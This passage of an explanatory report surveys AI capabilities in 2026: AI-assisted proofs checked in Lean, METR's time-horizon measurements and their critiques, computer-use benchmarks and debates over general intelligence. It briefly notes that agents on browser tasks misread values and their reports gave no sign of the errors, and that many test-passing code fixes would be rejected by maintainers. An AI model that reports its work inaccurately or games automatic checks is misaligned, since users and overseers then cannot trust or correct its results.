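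The larger limitation is that the test uses what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend an existing result with known techniques. In physics, before anyone can do a calculation with a checkable answer, somebody has to build a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into something that can be calculated. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, which they acknowledge they cannot quantify, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard, and they tend to propose problems that dwell on uninteresting details. The test also contains only hard questions, so it does not measure whether models are dependable on easy ones, which is the subject of Google's *Humanity's First Exam*.

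### How a proof checker works

A mathematical proof is harder to check than a numerical answer. One wrong step in hundreds of pages can invalidate it, and language models are good at writing wrong steps that look right. Proof checkers largely solve this problem. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean, which is also a programming language.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first writes the statement in exact symbols, including the definition that a number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. They then supply the proof, which is that if a = 2 × k and b = 2 × m, then a + b = 2 × (k + m), and k + m is the whole number that the definition requires. Lean translates the proof into many elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms or theorems that have already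 passed. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof, however plausible it sounds.

Users do not have to trust one kernel. Lean's developers (2026) list independent versions in several programming languages, and anyone can write another.

However, a checker cannot tell whether the statement is the one people care about. A proof of a subtly weaker statement, with a misleading name, would pass. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore sets out four criteria for accepting a famous result:

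1. Experts have confirmed that the formal statement says what it should.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Proof checkers accept the full proof.

Automatic checking also makes search worthwhile. If a model finds a correct proof of some theorem in one attempt out of a hundred, an expert checking by hand would have to read about 99 bad proofs for each good one, which makes the model nearly useless. An automatic checker lets the model make 500 attempts and discard the failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. In practice, agents check pieces of a proof as they go and use Lean's error messages to revise them. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises an early system of this type by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, which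 solved nine open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed.

The model can then train on its successful attempts through reinforcement learning. The improved model proves somewhat harder theorems, and those proofs are used in the next round of training. No human has to grade the attempts. However, the model must be able to prove some theorems to begin with, because failed attempts alone don't show which steps to reinforce.

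### What AI proved in 2026

As late as November 2025, the typical result was modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

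A year later, AI had settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

| Result in 2026 | What it settles | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Disproves a 1946 conjecture of Erdős | Internal OpenAI model |
| Jacobian conjecture, by July | Disproves it in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down | Internal OpenAI model |
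| Yang–Mills, October | Shows that a quantum theory of forces is well defined | OpenAI system |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Proves it | Claude, with a mathematician guiding it |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | Proves that one formula is far harder to compute than a similar one | Anthropic and OpenAI systems |

The unit distance and Jacobian results are both counterexamples. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. To disprove this, the OpenAI model had to find arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the unit distance problem the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

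The Jacobian conjecture said that if a polynomial formula sends each point to a new one, and stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then another polynomial formula can undo it. A counterexample is a formula that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Checking a counterexample takes a short calculation. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found this counterexample.

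VP ≠ VNP compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both multiply together one entry from each row and column, in every possible way, and combine the products. The determinant adds some products and subtracts others, which allows a fast method of computing it, while the permanent adds them all. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. This is a claim of impossibility, so no single example could prove it, and a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including ones that nobody has thought of. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the result the most important of the year in computational complexity, "for now".

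The other results concern physics and prime numbers. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the Navier–Stokes proof was the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, until OpenAI produced a computer-checked one. This solves half of another Millennium problem, and the other half was still open in late November. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

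The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for large enough s and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on the line where the real part of s is ½. The positions of these zeros control how irregularly the primes are spread. If all of them are on the line, the usual estimate for the number of primes up to x is never off by much more than the square root of x. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof he had found with Claude.

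The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but this matters little because dozens of other people compiled the code themselves. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day. They had exported the proof to a passive file so that no malicious code in it could interfere with the checkers. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

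### Which systems did this, and with how much help

The best evidence of what public models can do comes from tests of those models. Besides the physics results, the main test is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI reported that Astra, a public model, got a near-perfect score on its hardest tier. Models are graded on their final answers, not on proofs, so a model can score well by spotting a pattern it could not justify. Still, a model that gets nearly all of these problems right is at or above the level of research mathematicians on problems of this type.

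The unit distance, Navier–Stokes and zeta-zero results came from internal models, so they don't show that any model on sale in December 2026 could have produced them.

People also contributed in different ways. Alpöge chose the problem. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in an easier setting and then steered it to another where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. On this account, a strong mathematician and a strong model proved the hypothesis together, and nobody has shown that either could have done it alone.

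Teams of agents under human direction have mostly turned existing proofs into code that a checker accepts. The company Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff had done this in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This is extraordinary technical work, but the agents were working from a proof that humans had already written.

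### A closer look at one proof

A result about algorithms is easier to follow than the Riemann proof, and it allows a better estimate of what the AI added. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a simple method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two places on a map of n places, and the classic method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent even slightly, and many other results depended on these conjectures. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model refuted both conjectures.

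Earlier researchers had already supplied most of the argument by proving that a fast enough algorithm for a puzzle about triangles would give faster algorithms for both problems. The puzzle can be stated in terms of friendships. Groups A and B have n people each, and group C is much smaller, with n^τ people for some small τ. There are at most about n^(2−τ/2) friendships between A and B. The task is to determine, for each of these friendships, whether the two friends have a common friend in C.

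The obvious method compares every pair of friends with everyone in C, which takes n^(2−τ/2) × n^τ = n^(2+τ/2) steps. Multiplying two tables of numbers gives the answers for all n² possible pairs at once, but writing down n² answers already takes n² steps. To disprove the conjectures, an algorithm has to use fewer than n² steps, by a factor that grows as a power of n. It must get the benefit of multiplying whole tables while computing only the answers for pairs of friends.

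The model did this with a method for multiplying long, thin tables of numbers that Don Coppersmith had published in 1982. Nobody had successfully applied that method to this problem before. One of the two computer scientists who later wrote up the proof had thought of the same general approach years earlier and tried it with other multiplication methods, but it failed. A student's notes on the approach had gone unpublished since March 2023.

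After the result came out, this researcher tested two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The researcher gave each model the old notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some intermediate conjectures, and told it not to use the internet. Fable refuted the intermediate conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus in 27. A second prompt led both to a triangle algorithm fast enough to complete the result. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts. In one, Fable replied that it did not believe a refutation along those lines existed.

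The experiment was small, with a single run per model when the notes were included. But it suggests that the public models had the technical skill to complete the proof but didn't know how to approach it. The internal model found the approach, apparently without seeing the notes.

### Whether the proofs only recombine known methods

Ben Goertzel complains that Astra lacks a creative spark. This is one version of a common objection, that AI systems produce such results by combining known methods very fast. That was a fair description of most of the evidence in 2025, and it still fits the physics problems, which Chandra and colleagues chose partly because known techniques would solve them.

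The objection also fits the 3SUM proof, up to a point. Every ingredient was in the literature or in an expert's notes, and the researcher who ran the experiment believes that the model succeeded only because of the field's accumulated work. But specialists who knew the ingredients had not combined them in the right way, though some had tried. Much respected human mathematics consists of noticing that an old tool works on a new problem, and if that counts as mere recombination, the objection applies to most mathematicians too.

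The Navier–Stokes work has a similar background, in that people had already identified a promising approach. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on a rival to OpenAI's proof, relied on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. That programme used forcing, which means adding an outside force to the equations to make the fluid behave strangely. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize problem requires this force to be smooth.

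The objection is harder to sustain for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had said beforehand what a proof would require. Tao told an interviewer in March 2026 that such problems were prized partly because solving them would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that criterion, the proof ought to contain something new. Williams adds that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

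So far nobody can confirm that it does. A proof of 17 million lines might contain a deep new idea, or it might combine thousands of known techniques on a scale that no person could manage. The second possibility is easier to believe for a proof this long than for a short one. In late November, experts were still working through a 900-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Specialists will also need some time to say how much of the method for VP ≠ VNP is new.

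The recombination objection is therefore weaker than it was, though not refuted. Its defenders could strengthen it by naming an open problem they think recombination cannot solve. Otherwise, once a problem is solved, they can always say it must have needed only known methods.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies. Tao (2026) posted it in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object that companies treat this as a benchmark. They say solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026).

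The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) explains the reasoning in more detail in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems served as landmarks because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that rushes out a series of true-or-false verdicts skips these stages. The medallists also worry about students, who work on problems largely to develop the abilities they need for research.

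The declaration is mainly about what is good for mathematics, but it also affects how to read the evidence on AI. When a person proves a famous theorem, others can safely assume that the person understands it, can explain it and could probably use the idea elsewhere. That inference is riskier for a model trained extensively to produce proofs that pass a checker. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The two computer scientists who wrote up the model's 3SUM proof had to remove parts that the model had needlessly invented, add missing citations and make the argument readable. They also strengthened the result.

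Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the meaning of "understanding" has changed before, with computer-assisted proofs and with arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, as it sometimes does with human work. Nguyen's employer develops such systems, but the historical point is sound. It bears more on whether people will eventually understand these proofs than on whether the models do. Benchmarks that score only final answers or accepted proofs cannot show whether a model understands its proof. In a better test, the model would explain the proof's main idea to specialists, then use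 it on a problem where nobody has pointed out that it applies.

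## Checking the evidence on writing code and operating websites

Code, like a mathematical proof, can largely be checked for correctness. Operating a website is harder to practise and to score, because the agent has to read a screen designed for people. The best-known measurements of coding come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For websites and other graphical software, researchers mostly use benchmarks in which an agent operates a real or simulated computer.

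### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works alone for two hours.

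Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. They collected 170 tasks that a computer can score, from one-second questions to projects of up to 30 hours. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
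2. They paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
3. They ran each agent about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

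The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- p is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the time people take over the task.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average β as roughly 0.6. With that value, an agent succeeds on about 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and about 35% of tasks twice as long.

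### How far the figure falls at 80%

People who hand work to a model will usually want it to succeed more than half the time. Setting p to 80% in the formula gives t = h / 2^(1.39/0.6), or about a fifth of the 50% horizon. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, is typical, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. Kwa and colleagues had found that earlier models' 80% horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

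Part of the gap may come from the choice of a logistic curve, because a few careless failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) estimated in March that other reasonable fits would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The 50% figure also averages over large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for users than a 50% chance on every task, because GPT-5 will probably keep succeeding at the kinds of task it has succeeded at before. But users have to find out which kinds those are, and they can't tell much from a task's length.

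### The results of November 2026

By early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few failures, the data barely constrain the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR added a warning to its chart that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

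METR then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on the coding and optimisation tasks, but did worse on tasks that need judgement.

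Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. In March 2025, the best model METR had measured was at 59 minutes, so this is an increase of nearly five doublings in about 20 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but this pace roughly matches the reported rate. It is also much faster than the doubling every seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

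If the newest models' curves are about as steep as the older average, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to five to six hours at 80% and about eight minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The eight-minute figure is therefore not a literal estimate, but it shows that a long 50% horizon implies little about near-perfect reliability.

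GPT-6 Astra had the record for mathematics, but it scored 164 on Epoch AI's index of software-engineering benchmarks, slightly below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress may have been slower on tasks whose results are harder to check.

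### How certain the horizons are

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR's older set had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and the confidence intervals often extended a factor of two in both directions. A handful of tasks can decide the result in time ranges that contain few of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the 2025 results, points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of those lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. The smooth curve was a poor fit for this abrupt drop and put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes.

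The human times are uncertain as well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

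The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

People also failed at these tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original set. METR's standard calculation uses only the times from successful human attempts, so it leaves out how often people fail. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%. An agent that succeeds half the time on a hard task may therefore perform closer to the level of the people METR hired than "50%" suggests.

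Nguyen and Fithian also question whether every doubling is equally difficult. In their analysis, tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress between GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, and the models of early 2025 was within that easier range. Current models are far beyond it, so this is a better reason to discount the early part of the trend than to discount the latest results.

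### Whose hours, and what kind of programming

METR timed skilled people who were new to the projects. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert who knew the project would take. In a small experiment on problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take someone who knew the code well about 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

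There is good evidence that models write code as well as a skilled programmer who is new to a system and has a well-defined assignment. The evidence is weaker that they match an engineer who has worked on the system for years, which is often the kind of engineer employers want.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the agent seldom has to deal with other people or a changing situation. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of these tasks.

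Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the result on the messier half of the tasks should have been the main one. No model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on that half. Witkin also objects that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful timings per task, and paid by the hour, which rewarded working slowly. METR did offer bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the main one. Around a third of the tasks in the largest collection METR drew on also had public solutions that models might have seen in training.

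Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark supports no meaningful conclusions. The objections about recruitment and pay are good reasons not to treat 27 hours as the time "humans" need, but they don't explain why newer models keep completing tasks that older ones failed. Memorised solutions could explain some of that progress, but METR put the publicly available share of its later task set at about 15%, so memorisation would also have to account for much of the progress on private tasks. The 30% figure is also out of date.

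Criticism of automatic scoring has stronger support. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source software projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. A study listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*, from March 2026, found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes that recent agents wrote. A fix can pass every test and still be hard to read, break another part of the program or ignore the project's conventions.

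The gap may be larger inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores, so they are not METR's own measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But METR's results already give reasons to expect a large gap, since insiders are several times faster than contractors and real work is messier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work.

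### Rebuilding commercial games

Hobbyists have also used AI to recover the source code of video games, a task that nobody designed as a test. Game companies normally release only the finished program. A compiler has turned the readable source code into machine instructions and discarded most of the names and comments that explained it. Recovering usable source code means working out what each piece of the program does, writing new code for it, compiling that code and comparing the result with the original.

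Volunteer teams used to spend years reverse engineering a single video game. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI agents to do this work, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026). On 15 October, decomp.dev, a site for these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

This is persuasive evidence, because the programs are large and complicated, and the hobbyists were not selling a model. It also avoids the main weakness of METR's tasks, which is that researchers made them up. But the work has an unusually good check. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that rebuilding games suits agents because a computer can compare each attempt with the original. The game's designers had also already decided what the program should do. Turning an existing proof into Lean code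 has the same two advantages. Most programmers have no finished copy of the product to compare their work with, and deciding what to build is part of their job.

### How an agent operates a website

An agent that uses a website goes through the same loop as a coding agent, but it has to find out what happened by looking at a page. Suppose its goal is to change the delivery address on an order:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the goal and a record of the steps so far.
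2. The model finds the "Edit address" button in the image and replies with an action, such as a click at a point 840 pixels across and 412 down.
3. The harness makes the click, waits for the page to change and takes another screenshot.
4. The model checks whether an address form has appeared. If it has, the model chooses the next action. If a different page has opened, the model can go back and try again.

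Some harnesses send the page's underlying text instead of a screenshot, with a numbered list of its links, buttons and boxes. The model then picks a number rather than aiming a click, but it can miss information that appears only in a picture or in the layout. Screenshots work with almost any program a person can see, so many benchmarks use them.

The checking step catches some mistakes better than others. A click on the wrong button usually opens something unexpected, which the model can notice in the next screenshot. But if the model reads a 3 as an 8 and types the wrong number into a form, the next page may look normal.

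### Scores on computer-use benchmarks

The first widely used test was OSWorld, which researchers from the University of Hong Kong, Carnegie Mellon, Waterloo and elsewhere launched in 2024. An agent gets a real operating system and 361 tasks, such as editing files, changing images and sending email, and a program checks the results. The best models at the time completed about 12%. By late 2025 the record was 72.6%, above the human average for the first time, and in August 2026 an agent from a company in Hangzhou reached 90.2%, as 沈 (2026) reported in *杭州AI团队登顶全球权威测试榜单*. The company attributes much of its success to the harness (the software around the model), so the figure reflects the whole system, not just the model.

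OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version, and scores on it are lower. An agent called Sai, from the company Simular, scored 73% in August 2026, compared with 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% at its launch in September was therefore about level with the best specialised agent. (It is a coincidence that 72.6% was also the 2025 record on the original OSWorld.)

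Both versions mainly score whether the final result is right. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals, many of which depend on earlier ones, and uses language models to judge whether an agent has met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld. Common errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal. Checking only the final result cannot show which of these errors made an agent fail, and they need different fixes.

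The most recent result is much higher. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 8 December 2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents used only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Several models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points through faulty clicks or typing. Artificial Analysis looked for ways to make the tasks harder but found no fair ones that separated the best models by how well they used the browser.

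| Benchmark | System | Published in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' browser tasks | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Opus 5.5 | December | 98% |
| OSWorld | 实在Agent | August | 90.2% |
| OSWorld-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | September | 75.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Sai | August | 73% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | September | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra | September | 41.4% |

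Astra appears three times in the table, with scores from 41.4% to 98%, so the choice of tasks matters a lot. Its score on AutomationBench is 31 points lower than on OSWorld 2.0, but a difference in task length could produce this gap even if Astra were equally reliable at each step. An agent that completes 72.6% of tasks of one length, with the same reliability at every step, would complete about 41.4% of tasks 2.75 times as long, because 0.726^2.75 ≈ 0.414. Stricter scoring or less familiar software could also produce the gap, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

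On the browser tasks, the top models scored about two points higher and cost a half to a third as much when Artificial Analysis gave them code tools in place of the browser. Operating a website like a person is most valuable where no better connection exists, as with many older business systems. A high score for clicking matters less where a good programmer would write a script instead.

### How small errors add up

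An agent can be very reliable at each step and still usually fail at a long task, because one bad step can make the whole task fail. If every step has to succeed and each has the same independent chance p of doing so, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent with a 98% chance of success at each step would therefore complete a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50).

This assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the effective success rate per step rises to p + (1 − p) × r. The table shows the result for an agent that first gets 98% of its steps right:

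| Number of steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 67% |

Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. A modest improvement in checking can therefore make much longer tasks possible, which may be one reason time horizons have grown so quickly. Kwa and colleagues found some direct evidence of this when they examined failed runs from two older models. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. The later o1 did so in only two of 32, but it gave up too early in half of its failures.

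The arithmetic is a simplification. If errors occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32, but Kwa and colleagues at METR measured a quarter to a sixth. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, failed every attempt at a third of the two-hour tasks. More careful checking would not have helped on those tasks if the model lacked a skill they required.

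The remaining errors on the browser tasks are especially hard to correct. Artificial Analysis found that agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and that their reports usually gave no sign of these errors. An agent cannot correct a mistake it has not noticed, and neither can a user who relies on its report. On a live website, even an agent that notices its mistake may be unable to undo it. For example, it may not be able to recover a wrong payment. Few of METR's original tasks had such consequences for a single mistake.

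## Deciding whether many skills show general intelligence

Frontier models do well at all four skills, at least on tasks with checkable results. The argument's second premise is that these skills are all instances of one general capacity. Philosophers have mostly debated whether such a capacity best explains what models do, while psychologists and computer scientists have looked for signs of one in models' test scores.

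### The argument from behaviour

The most careful case for a general capacity is the *Nature* comment of February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of how they talk, behave and solve problems. Nobody looks inside anyone's head first.
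2. It is only fair to assess machines in the same way.
3. Frontier models already do more than people usually ask of one another.
4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it to diagnose measles from a rash, a fever and a cough, although none of these symptoms proves the diagnosis on its own. Chen and colleagues likewise say that no single test is decisive and any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that evidence accumulates.

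They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think models have passed the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary because hardly any humans would pass it. AI has since helped settle several famous open problems, so some systems may have reached part of the third tier too.

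The first tier is the weakest evidence. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human, instead of the real person, 73% of the time. The cues the judges used were therefore not a reliable sign of a human mind.

The expert tier is more convincing because it covers so many fields. But the results could instead come from developers training models heavily on each kind of task. For example, a model may have trained on most of the world's published olympiad solutions, more than a human medalist has usually read.

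### Objections that deny intelligence of any kind

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses perfectly without any intelligence. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour and store them in a table. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It could pass as human for an hour just by looking up each reply.

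Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, used a version of this example against Chen and colleagues in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He says the only intelligence involved would be that of the table's programmers, so intelligence cannot consist of the ability to do human tasks.

A common reply is that the table could never exist. If a conversation had 100 turning points with only ten sensible continuations at each, the table would need 10^100 entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin thinks the table still shows that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right behaviour, and he regards language models as proof that such a system can also be a practical size.

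Maudlin is right that the example refutes any definition of intelligence as behaviour alone. But an inference to the best explanation only requires intelligence to explain the behaviour better than the alternatives do, and a table too large to exist is not one of them. His remark about language models also assumes the point in dispute. A model that fits in a data centre cannot store an answer to every possible question, so it has to work out many of its answers. For example, GPT-6 Astra's success on unpublished physics problems is hard to explain as retrieval.

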